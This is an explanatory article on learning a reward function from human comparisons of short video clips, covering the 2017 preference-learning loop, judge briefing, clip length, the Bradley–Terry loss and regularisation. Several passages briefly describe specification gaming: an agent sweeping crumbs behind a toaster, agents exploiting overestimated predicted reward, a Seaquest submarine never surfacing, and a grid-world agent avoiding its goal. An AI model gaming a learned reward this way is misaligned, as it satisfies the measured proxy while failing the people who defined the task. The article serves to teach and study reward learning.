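# Learning a reward function from human comparisons of short video clips, and choosing which clips to ask about

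## The problem and the training loop in outline

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a computer program to do a task when nobody has a usable formula for scoring its performance. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better clip. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its output becomes the score that the program learns to maximise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games.

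### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error inside an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulation of a robot. At each time step the agent receives an observation (the last few frames of the game, or the angles and speeds of the robot's joints) and returns an action (a joystick move, or a set of torques for the joints). The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations. In the 2017 work the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. A trajectory is a record of the observations and actions in order.

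Normally the environment also returns a number at each step, the reward, and the agent learns to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count a little less than early ones, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ is just below 1. In the 2017 robot experiments γ was 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away still counted more than a third as much as an immediate one. The total matters because the benefits of a good action often come later. For example, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed, which at first takes it away from its goal.

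The reward defines the task. Atari games come with a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks people might want a robot to do have no score, so somebody has to write a reward function.

### Easier to recognise than to write down

Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to specify. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor measures cleanliness directly. A programmer could instead reward something measurable that usually goes with cleanliness, such as having few crumbs in the camera image. But then an agent that sweeps the crumbs behind the toaster would score as well as one that removes them.

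OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the laboratory's announcement of the work, describes how the team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand for the Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Their formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with the robot's height (weight 0.3), the power going into its joints (0.1) and its backward drift (0.05). The three weights can't be derived from the meaning of "backflip", and the formula has no term for landing upright. The robot did flip, but the team judged its flip much less elegant than that of a Hopper trained on about 900 human comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

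This evidence comes from one task and a pair of videos, judged by the people who built the method. It is also slightly at odds with the paper, where Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. Doing so is evidently possible, though it took longer and produced a worse flip.

A person with no expertise, on the other hand, can tell in two seconds whether a robot is flipping. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this person to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform the skill at the athlete's level but often gives useful feedback.

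### Why not demonstrate the task, or score every step

An alternative is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy a person's recorded actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain those actions, and the agent then trains on that function. Both methods need someone who can perform the task using the agent's body. A person can guide a robot arm through a grasp by hand, but it is much harder to control a machine that has many joints and a nonhuman shape, and the simulated robots of 2017 also took between ten and forty actions per second.

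Fast movements are hard to demonstrate even on a robot with a familiar body. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, give the example of teaching a robot to throw a basketball, and add that the demonstrator may first have to become an expert at the task. Swarm robotics, which motivated Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) in *APRIL*, is harder still because the target behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so the expert can't specify a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate what it should do.

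A person could also replace the missing reward by scoring the agent's behaviour as it happens. Researchers had done this before 2017, with agents that learned only while the trainer was giving feedback. But long training runs produce too much behaviour for a person to score. Each Atari agent in the 2017 experiments trained for 50 million time steps, at 15 steps per second of play, or more than 900 hours. Someone scoring all of that at normal speed, eight hours a day, would need nearly four months for one agent.

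The person judges a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a second network, the reward predictor, extends those judgements to the rest. In the backflip training, the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which amount to 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1 percent of that experience. Christiano and colleagues give "less than 1%" as the general figure. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), gives around 0.1 percent, which looks too low for the backflip at least.

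### Three processes at once

The reward predictor takes an observation and an action and outputs the predicted reward for that time step. Three processes involving the predictor and the policy run in parallel.

1. The agent acts in the environment. The reward predictor scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher predicted reward.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds out of the agent's trajectories and sends pairs of them to a judge, who answers left, right, tie or can't tell. A pair put to a judge is a query, and the judge's answer is a comparison.
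3. A supervised learning algorithm, meaning one that learns from labelled examples, refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

The first process sends trajectories to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third sends the predictor's new weights back to the first. The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps training against the latest version of the predictor while the judge is deciding or away.

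Suppose that partway through the backflip training the Hopper crouches, pushes off, tips backwards through a third of a turn and falls over. The reward predictor scores every time step, and the learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. No person ever sees nearly all of the agent's behaviour, but this stretch appears in a candidate pair for which several reward predictors, trained on different resamples of the comparisons, predict different winners. The system therefore selects the pair as a query. The other clip shows the Hopper bouncing upright on the spot. The judge (one of the authors, for this task) watches both clips and picks the failed flip as closer to a backflip, which takes a few seconds.

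The system stores the two clips with the judge's answer. When the third process refits the predictor, it shifts the predicted rewards so that their sum is higher for the failed flip than for the bounce. The answer applies to the whole clip, so it doesn't show whether the push-off or the rotation was the good part. The predictor can learn that only from many comparisons, as backward rotation appears repeatedly in the winning clips while other movements appear in both winning and losing clips.

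The new weights then go back to the first process, where they affect later policy updates but not the one the agent already made from this stretch. Tipping backwards now earns more predicted reward than it used to, so the policy moves towards doing more of it. In time the agent produces half turns and then whole ones, and the judge sees clips of those instead.

The judge therefore has to keep answering as training goes on, which is called online feedback. Leike and colleagues explain that without it, the agent keeps exploring situations on which the predictor has had no feedback, and it learns strange behaviour where the predictor overestimates the reward. They also describe the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. In practice, this lets the first process use any reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the environment and tolerates a reward that keeps changing.

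### Work before 2017

Most of this loop existed in some form by 2014. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) defined a trajectory preference query as a pair of short trajectories that start from the same state, from which an expert picks the one more like the target behaviour. The clips were mostly 10 or 20 time steps long. In a bicycle-balancing task they were 300 steps long, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

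Their system assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever clip is closer to what that policy would have done. Instead of learning a general reward function, it maintained a probability distribution over possible target policies. To choose a query, it could draw two policies from the distribution and look for a starting state from which they behaved differently. A second, slower method estimated how far the answer to each possible query would shift the distribution.

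Choosing queries helped much more on some tasks than on others. On mountain car, the underpowered car problem described above, the learner needed more than 500 random queries to match what it achieved with 50 from the slower method. Selection also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart, but hardly at all with the bicycle or with a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand. In the handstand task, the learner identified the target after only 25 random queries, which left little room for improvement. These experiments were small. The policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers and worked on hand-made features, and the expert was a program that compared the clips with a target policy designed by the researchers.

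In Akrour and colleagues' method, the agent shows a whole trajectory, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The algorithm chooses the next policy to show by its expected usefulness, counting both the case where the new trajectory wins and the case where the old one remains the best. They tested this on mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, again with a program playing the expert. In the cancer task, the policy sets drug doses over twelve months to keep tumour size and toxicity down. After about 15 rankings, the algorithm caught up with an inverse reinforcement learning method that started from an expert demonstration.

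In *APRIL*, a clustering algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings, and the system described each run by the share of time it spent in each group. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that this line of work relied on hand-coded features, which is not quite right for *APRIL*. The tighter restriction was that the value of a run had to be a weighted sum of those shares. Akrour and colleagues also noticed a drawback of judging whole runs, since an expert may like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it. They proposed learning preferences over fragments as future work.

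Daniel and colleagues used a real robot and a human expert, who gave numerical ratings between −1000 and 1000 instead of comparisons. They argued that ranking a run against the previous best yields only one bit of information, whereas psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a simple stimulus. Because people rate inconsistently, the researchers modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that allows for noise in the data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The system asked for a rating only when its uncertainty about a run was large compared with the estimated noise in the expert's ratings.

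With this set-up, a five-fingered robot hand learned to grasp a weighted cardboard box in three trials of about 150 attempts each, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the trial with 27 ratings, a thumb joint failed and the hand had to find a different grasp. The system asked for more ratings because the new attempts resembled nothing the expert had rated. With a simple hand-coded reward based on the total force at the fingertips, the hand lifted the box off the table but not the right way up. The researchers again chose the features in advance, deciding that the reward should depend on fingertip forces.

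In 2017, Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale, and they present their work that way. They used deep networks for both the policy and the reward, without hand-supplied features. Their Atari predictor worked from screen images, and their robotics tasks had up to dozens of degrees of freedom, while Akrour's group had dealt with four at most. Wilson had already used short clips, but Akrour's group had not. Short clips are quick to judge, so Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time. They also dropped Wilson's condition that both clips start from the same state, since it requires a simulator that can be reset at will. As a result, the judge sometimes has to compare a robot that is already falling when the clip begins with one that is standing comfortably. Daniel had used ratings, but Christiano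 and colleagues went back to comparisons because they found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the robotics tasks.

The other addition was the use of judges from outside the research team. Contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm answered most of the human queries in the benchmark tasks, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The authors answered the queries for two of the eight robotics tasks because time was short. They also did all the judging for the new behaviours, so the backflip is not evidence that non-experts can teach one.

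Researchers later used the same method to train language models, with people comparing pieces of text instead of clips. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from there to instruction-following models and ChatGPT. He describes it as now one component of post-training, the stages that make a language model usable after its initial training on text.

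## Preparing the task and collecting comparisons from people

Before the loop starts, the researchers must decide what the agent may learn from the environment itself, how long the clips should be, what to ask about them, and what to tell the people who answer.

### Removing hints from the environment

A benchmark environment can reveal part of the goal even when the reward is hidden, mainly through the rule for ending an episode (one attempt at the task). In the standard Hopper task, the episode ends when the robot falls. If the predicted reward is positive at most steps, the agent can collect more of it just by staying up, even if no judge ever preferred an upright robot. If the predicted reward is mostly negative, the agent can do better by falling early. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct this, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both clips' totals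 equally.

Christiano and colleagues therefore removed all variable-length episodes. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent has to learn about like the rest of the reward. In the Atari games, they stopped signaling to the agent when it lost a life or the game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent treated it as one continuous episode. When the synthetic judge (a program that answers from the true reward) compared clips, they replaced the end of the game with a penalty in every game except Pong.

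This substitution can go wrong. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same arrangement with a different learning algorithm, and their agents never learned to bring the submarine in Seaquest up for air. The penalty for ending a game was small, and staying underwater gave the submarine more time to shoot enemies, which outweighed the penalty.

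The second leak is the score on the screen. The Atari predictor works from images, so it could in theory learn to predict reward from the score alone and ignore the rest of the game. The 2017 team painted the score area black in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. The masking has to be exact. Ibarz's group also trained on recordings of expert play, and at one point blanked the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own frames. In the games where training relied most on the recordings, the agent's scores dropped to zero.

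The team removed the torque penalties for a different reason. The standard robotics rewards subtract points when the joints apply a lot of torque, which a person watching a video can't see. The judges couldn't have taught the agent to avoid it, so the agent would have lost points on the benchmark for something it was never taught.

The same limit applies outside benchmarks, since a reward function learned from video comparisons can only reflect what the videos show. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed twelve people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving cans. Some said they would have considered power use and contact force if they had been able to see them. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, asked crowd workers to favour walking robots that went far "while minimizing energy costs", but the detailed rules mention only falls, gait, posture and distance,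 so the answers probably contained little information about energy.

Hiding the score and the episode endings ensures that any success in the experiment comes from the comparisons. Someone who only wants a working robot could reasonably keep the automatic stop after a fall, since it takes no human time.

### How long a clip should be

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. In Atari they lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

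Christiano and colleagues tested whether they needed clips with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system. They trained the simulated robots on comparisons of single time steps instead, using 700 answers from the synthetic judge and averaging the results of five runs. The agents did much worse, and the team concluded that matching the normal results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They didn't try this in Atari, where the predictor needs four consecutive frames as input.

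A program gave the answers in this test, so human confusion can't explain the deficit. Comparing two single steps provides less information than comparing two clips of up to 60 steps each. People also struggle to judge single frames, which often lack the context needed to tell how a game is going.

Making clips longer helps only up to a point. The team found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. The judge gives only one answer per comparison, however many steps the clips contain.

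The judge's time is scarce, so the team looked at how judging time depended on clip length. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear growth held. Even shorter clips would give less information and save little time. Doubling the length would roughly double the judging time but give less than twice the information, so answering two shorter queries is a better use of the judge's time.

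The rule gives a good length for a typical clip, but some tasks may need longer ones. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, are confusing and hard to evaluate.

### Comparisons or scores

The 2017 team tested whether comparisons still work better than scores without human inconsistency. In this ablation, a program supplied the exact total of the true reward for each clip, and the predictor learned to reproduce that total by minimising the squared error. Exact scores contain more information than comparisons, since a comparison can be derived from two scores. Even so, comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. In Atari the two methods gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better.

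The team's explanation is the scale of the rewards. Suppose that clips of a clumsy robot have totals between 0 and 2, while clips of a competent one have totals near 100. Predicting 90 for a clip worth 100 gives a squared error of 100, while predicting 0 for a clip worth 2 gives an error of only 4. Training therefore mainly reduces errors on the large totals and does little to capture the differences between poor clips, which a clumsy robot needs to learn from. With comparisons, choosing correctly between 0 and 2 matters as much as choosing correctly between 90 and 100.

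In the Atari games the team had avoided this difficulty by clipping the rewards, so the predictor effectively had to learn only their sign. Clipping wouldn't work for the robot tasks, where the relative size of rewards matters.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they don't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. The predictor can learn the difference only if it happens to receive pairs that involve rewards in between. This also hurt their Seaquest agents. Collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies, but the comparisons didn't show how much more.

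The form of the question can also change which behaviour people appear to want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI judges.

Even the wording of a comparison has some effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. They could judge a path by the points collected along it or by the quality of the driver's decisions. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination rates well on points but poorly on decisions.

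The 2017 method assumes that people use the first standard, because it explains each answer by the sum of the rewards within each clip. When participants were left to themselves, their answers fitted the second standard better. The researchers then changed the question for groups of nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards judging paths by points collected. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

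Explicit training also changed people's answers, but it didn't always improve the learned reward. Participants trained to add up the points on a path did judge paths by their points, but the reward functions fitted to their answers produced good driving less often than those fitted to untrained people's answers. In another experiment, people learned to judge decisions in the delivery game and then judged a different game, where the training had no measurable effect on their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason, since these participants reported more trouble focusing than those trained to add up points.

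### Briefing the judges

The 2017 instructions are close to the "immediate outcomes" wording. Contractors had to select the clip "in which better things happen", judging only the events they saw in it. In Atari they had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so having more lives or being on a later level earned no credit. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they treated its play as average, but dying during the clip was definitely bad. Contractors had to judge only what the clips showed because the predictor can attribute an answer only to the time steps in the two clips. If a contractor rewards something that happened earlier, the credit goes to the wrong observations.

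The contractors also received a short guide to each task:

- **Hopper:** The first priority is for the robot's centre, defined as the joint nearest its pointy end, to move to the right. Moving left is worse than standing still. If the clips are roughly equal on this, the one with the higher centre wins.
- **Ant:** The first priority for this four-legged robot is to stand upright, or failing that to have its centre as high as possible. If both robots are upright or neither is, the one moving faster to the right wins.
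- **Pong:** Knocking the ball past the opponent's orange paddle on the left is good. Letting it past the agent's green paddle on the right is bad.

In these guides, the researchers decided in advance much of what makes one clip better than another. A judge who follows the Hopper guide applies the researchers' ranking of two criteria and need not have any preference of her own about hopping. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, the researchers even specified that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. The benchmark tasks therefore show that people can communicate a known rule by choosing between clips, but they are weaker evidence that the method can discover a goal that nobody has put into words.

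A guide doesn't always make short clips understandable. People who have never played a game often can't tell from short clips what it is about, so each contractor had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Yuan's group asked for at least ten minutes of play.

Their project was much larger, with about 100 paid workers who had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers received written rules for each task and five example answers with the researchers' reasoning. The group tested this preparation on a simulated left turn across traffic, for which the researchers had labelled 300 clips themselves. Workers who had seen the examples were more accurate than workers with only the task description. Accuracy rose again, to 98 percent agreement with the researchers, when the group discarded batches of answers that did badly on queries with known expert answers.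 Part of that gain is automatic, since the filter removes people who disagree with the researchers. The filter also works only where the researchers are sure of the right answer.

### Four possible answers

In 2017, contractors answered with the arrow keys. The system stored each usable answer with the two clips and a pair of weights giving each clip's share of the preference.

| Answer | Key | Weights (left, right) | Effect on the predictor |
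|---|---|---|---|
| Left is better | Left | 1, 0 | Raises the left clip's total relative to the right's |
| Right is better | Right | 0, 1 | Raises the right clip's total relative to the left's |
| Tie | Up | ½, ½ | Pulls the two totals together |
| Can't tell | Down | None; the system drops the pair | None |

Judges need to distinguish "tie" from "can't tell" because a tie is evidence that two clips are equally good, so pressing "tie" out of confusion gives the predictor false information. In the pendulum task, the researchers expected many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, where it had drifted off the screen. They asked the Atari judges to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, since every such answer wastes a query.

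Later projects have offered fewer options. Yuan and colleagues let workers answer left, right or equal, and told them to use "equal" when they couldn't decide, so ties can't be distinguished from confusion. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people from outside the research team each compared 50 pairs of videos per task. The videos showed a simulated robot arm pressing a button or opening a door, and people had to choose one from each pair. This keeps every query, but when the videos are equally good, people can only guess or answer out of habit.

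Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, cite evidence that letting people decline a comparison can reduce noise. They also describe an experiment by Wilde and colleagues in which judges moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one option. The judges found the slider slightly harder to use, but it improved learning significantly.

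### Speed and delay

In 2017, contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to answer a query, or 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. Each experiment with human judges took 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run. Ibarz's group assumed 750 answers an hour, so their full schedule of 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours.

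These rates depend on short clips. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people compared videos of complete attempts to move a can, each up to 8 seconds long. They took about 12 seconds per pair with a plain interface modelled on the 2017 one. They got faster with practice.

People's availability also limits the process. Ibarz's group could add synthetic answers every 100,000 agent steps, but they collected human answers only about every six hours, or around every 1.2 million steps. At that pace, a run of 50 million steps takes about ten days, and for most of that time the agent trains on a reward predictor that has received no new answers.

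In 2017 the contractors booked time slots in a spreadsheet, and sometimes they had to wait because the server had run out of clips. One person judging the Hopper departed from the usual schedule, which made the robot's progress irregular. When answers arrive in bursts, too many cover the same stage of the agent's behaviour and too few cover the next. The team lists this uneven timing, mistakes and inconsistency between contractors as possible reasons why human answers were sometimes less useful than synthetic ones in Atari.

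### Fatigue and disagreement

Comparing hundreds of similar clips is dull work. One of the twelve people whom Lyu's group interviewed called it "incredibly tedious" after only 36 pairs. Another missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Kaufmann and colleagues list habits known from survey research, such as giving the same answer repeatedly to save effort. They knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects this kind of judging.

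Lyu's second experiment gives some idea of how reliable judges are, though it doesn't isolate the effect of fatigue. Forty-two people each judged 115 pairs, of which 10 were repeats. Half used the plain interface, and half used one that marked key moments such as collisions, showed where a video was unusual, began with clearly different pairs and suggested a break after an inconsistent answer. People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79 percent of the time with the plain interface and 89 percent with the other. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so people seem to be bad at judging their own consistency.

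With the aids, judging took an average of 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or 39 percent longer. If we ignore ties and assume each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong, 79 percent agreement between repeated answers implies an error rate of about 12 percent, and 89 percent implies about 6 percent. On those assumptions, the aids halved the error rate, which seems worth the extra time. But a judge who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent, so the true error rates could be higher.

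Judges also disagree with each other, and sometimes with the researchers who wrote the instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a language-model project by Ziegler and colleagues, in which paid workers agreed with the researchers on only 38 percent of items in a sentiment task and 46 percent in a summarising task. Much of this disagreement reflects the difficulty of the question, since the researchers agreed with each other on only 60 percent of a small sample. The survey also reports 77 percent agreement in a 2020 project whose researchers stayed in close contact with their judges.

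Some disagreement remains even with careful instructions because people want different things. For *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators compared a planned route for a self-driving car with the route an expert driver took, and marked any additional danger. They had a set procedure and a purpose-built interface but still disagreed, partly because some people drive more cautiously than others. The researchers concluded that reliable results require several trained annotators. Using several annotators keeps one person's taste from dominating, but the predictor then learns a blend of their standards.

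In simple games, the error rate can be fairly low. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of human answers. When they added errors at that rate to synthetic answers, performance dropped little in most games but fell significantly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

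## Fitting a reward predictor to the comparisons

A judge compares two whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for every time step. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat reward as a hidden quantity that explains the judge's choices. They add up the rewards a network predicts for the steps in each clip, then use a formula to turn the two totals into the probability that the judge picks the first clip. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded answers.

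### From clip totals to probabilities

Write S₁ and S₂ for the predicted totals of the two clips. The formula is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952 to score items from pairwise comparisons. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(S₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip's total increases relative to the second's.

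Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings determines the expected result of a game, and a gap of 1.5 in predicted reward corresponds to about 260 Elo points. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but a clip rarely appears in more than one query, so fitting a separate rating to each clip would be pointless. The network instead computes a clip's rating from what happens in it, so an answer about one clip also changes the ratings of similar clips.

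The total is a plain sum, without the discount rate the agent applies to later rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the judge doesn't care when in the clip something happens. They consider discounting a reasonable alternative, but it would make little difference over one or two seconds.

### The loss, and what a tie does to it

To fit the network, the team minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a clear answer, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the clip the judge chose. With the weights μ₁ and μ₂ that the system stores for each answer, the loss for one comparison is

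−(μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred))

Suppose the predicted totals are S₁ = 2.0 and S₂ = 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so P is 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82 = 0.20 if the judge picks clip 1 and −log 0.18 = 1.70 if the judge picks clip 2. In the second case, training changes the weights to narrow or reverse the gap.

A tie has weights of one half each, so its loss is the average of those two numbers, 0.95. The loss is smallest when the predictor gives both clips a probability of one half, but even then it is log 2, or 0.69. Ties can therefore make a well-fitted predictor look bad. They are common in games with rare rewards, where often neither clip contains a reward and the synthetic judge answers "tie". Christiano and colleagues found that ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common.

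Ibarz and colleagues compared the predictor's loss in nine Atari games with the lowest loss possible given the share of ties. The loss was fairly close to this minimum in BeamRider, Breakout and two games with rare rewards, and 50 to 100 percent above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest. It was worst in Enduro, at more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play the game well. The score in Enduro rises continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the synthetic judge then picks a winner. The predictor missed many of these tiny differences but learned about crashes, which lose the agent far more points. A reward predictor with a high loss can therefore still be useful, at least when the judge draws finer distinctions than the task needs.

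### Allowing for random answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, the model expects one wrong answer in about 22,000. People do worse than that, because they press the wrong key or look away however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so the probability becomes

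0.9 × P + 0.05

In the example, 0.82 becomes 0.79. The loss is then 0.24 if the judge agrees with the predictor and 1.54 if not. The correction makes little difference here but a large one when the predictor is confident:

| Gap between totals | P | Loss if judge agrees: plain | Corrected | Loss if judge disagrees: plain | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
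| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

The correction limits the loss from any single answer to −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Without it, one accidental wrong answer at a gap of 10 adds as much to the loss as 50 agreeing answers at a gap of 1.5.

The correction also changes how strongly a surprising answer affects training, as measured by the size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap. When an answer contradicts the predictor, the plain version gives a slope of 0.82 at a gap of 1.5 and almost 1 at a gap of 10. The corrected version gives 0.63 and 0.0008, so at the larger gap the answer has almost no effect, as if it were a slip. This is sensible when the judge is careless. But when the predictor is confidently wrong, it also discards the answers that would correct it, so the predictor mustn't become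 overconfident from too little evidence.

If a judge answers at random 10 percent of the time, 5 percent of their answers on obvious pairs will be wrong, because half of the random answers are right by chance. This is at the low end of the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Ibarz's group observed in its human judges.

### Keeping the network from memorising the answers

The predictors were small for deep learning but large compared with the data. The predictor for the simulated robots had two hidden layers of 64 units each. There are 4,096 weights between those layers alone, while a typical run had 700 comparisons, each providing at most about one bit of information.

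The Atari predictor takes four consecutive grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers process the frames, each with 16 filters that detect small patterns anywhere in the image. These layers feed a layer of 64 units, followed by a single output. The network has more than 60,000 adjustable weights, fitted to 5,500 human comparisons. It doesn't receive the agent's action. Ibarz and colleagues tried adding the action and saw no improvement.

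A network of this size can overfit, meaning it memorises the answers it has seen, including the mistakes, and predicts new ones badly. Christiano and colleagues used several safeguards against this.

They trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on its own resample of the comparisons. Each resample was the same size as the database and drawn from it at random with replacement, so it repeated some comparisons and left out about 37 percent. The team normalised the three outputs separately and averaged them to get the reward. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between the predictors, but it can't remove an error they share. The team also used the disagreement between the predictors to pick queries. Ibarz's group trained its agents with a single predictor, so the ensemble isn't essential.

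**Held-out data.** For each predictor, the team held out a fraction 1/e of the data, again about 37 percent, as a validation set, presumably the comparisons that the resample missed. With 700 comparisons, this leaves about 440 for training and 260 for validation. That is a lot of data to hold out when every comparison takes human time, though a comparison held out from one predictor can still be used to train the other two.

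**Adjustable regularisation.** ℓ2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages the extreme weights that memorising tends to require. Choosing its size is difficult because the amount of data grows throughout training. The team therefore adjusted the penalty continuously, aiming for a loss on the held-out comparisons (the validation loss) that was 10 to 50 percent higher than the training loss. In Ibarz and colleagues' version of the rule, the penalty rises by 0.1 percent per learning step if the validation loss is more than 50 percent above the training loss, because the network is then memorising. If the difference is below 10 percent, the penalty is probably holding back useful learning, and it falls at the same rate. At this rate, the penalty takes about 700 steps to double.

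Training for the Atari predictor and some others uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that no prediction can depend on just a few units.

The comparisons do not determine the reward's level and only loosely determine its scale, so the team normalises the predictions to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent uses them.

Ibarz's group added random noise to the pixels and a small penalty on the square of each predicted reward. The penalty keeps predictions near zero unless people's answers support larger values.

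Christiano and colleagues tested regularisation by removing the ℓ2 penalty and keeping dropout. They averaged five runs for each robotics task and three for each Atari game. They published the learning curves but drew no conclusion from them in the text, although they did discuss the ablations of clip length and online feedback. The test was lenient because the answers came from the synthetic judge, which makes no mistakes, so the network had no wrong answers to memorise. The penalty presumably matters more with human judges.

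### What the comparisons leave open

More comparisons reduce overfitting, but some properties of the reward stay undetermined however many the judge supplies.

The simplest property that the comparisons leave undetermined is the level of the predicted reward, which came up earlier with the Hopper's early endings. Two predictors that differ by a constant c at every step have the same loss on any set of comparisons between clips of equal length, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

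Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does no harm in an endless episode, because it raises every policy's discounted total by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.995 from the robotics tasks, that is 200c. But if the agent can end the episode, the constant makes it more or less rewarding to continue, depending on its sign. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal forever. In their own grid worlds with endings, the standard method did very badly with both human and synthetic answers unless they corrected for this effect. They suspect this is partly why so many researchers, including the 2017 team, force all episodes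 to the same length.

A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for every step after it. If the episode ends after the first step of a three-step clip, that clip contains the constant once, while a full clip contains it three times. The constant no longer cancels when the two are compared, so the answer contains some information about it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 30 random grid worlds. The fitted values moved towards the right level but did not reach it.

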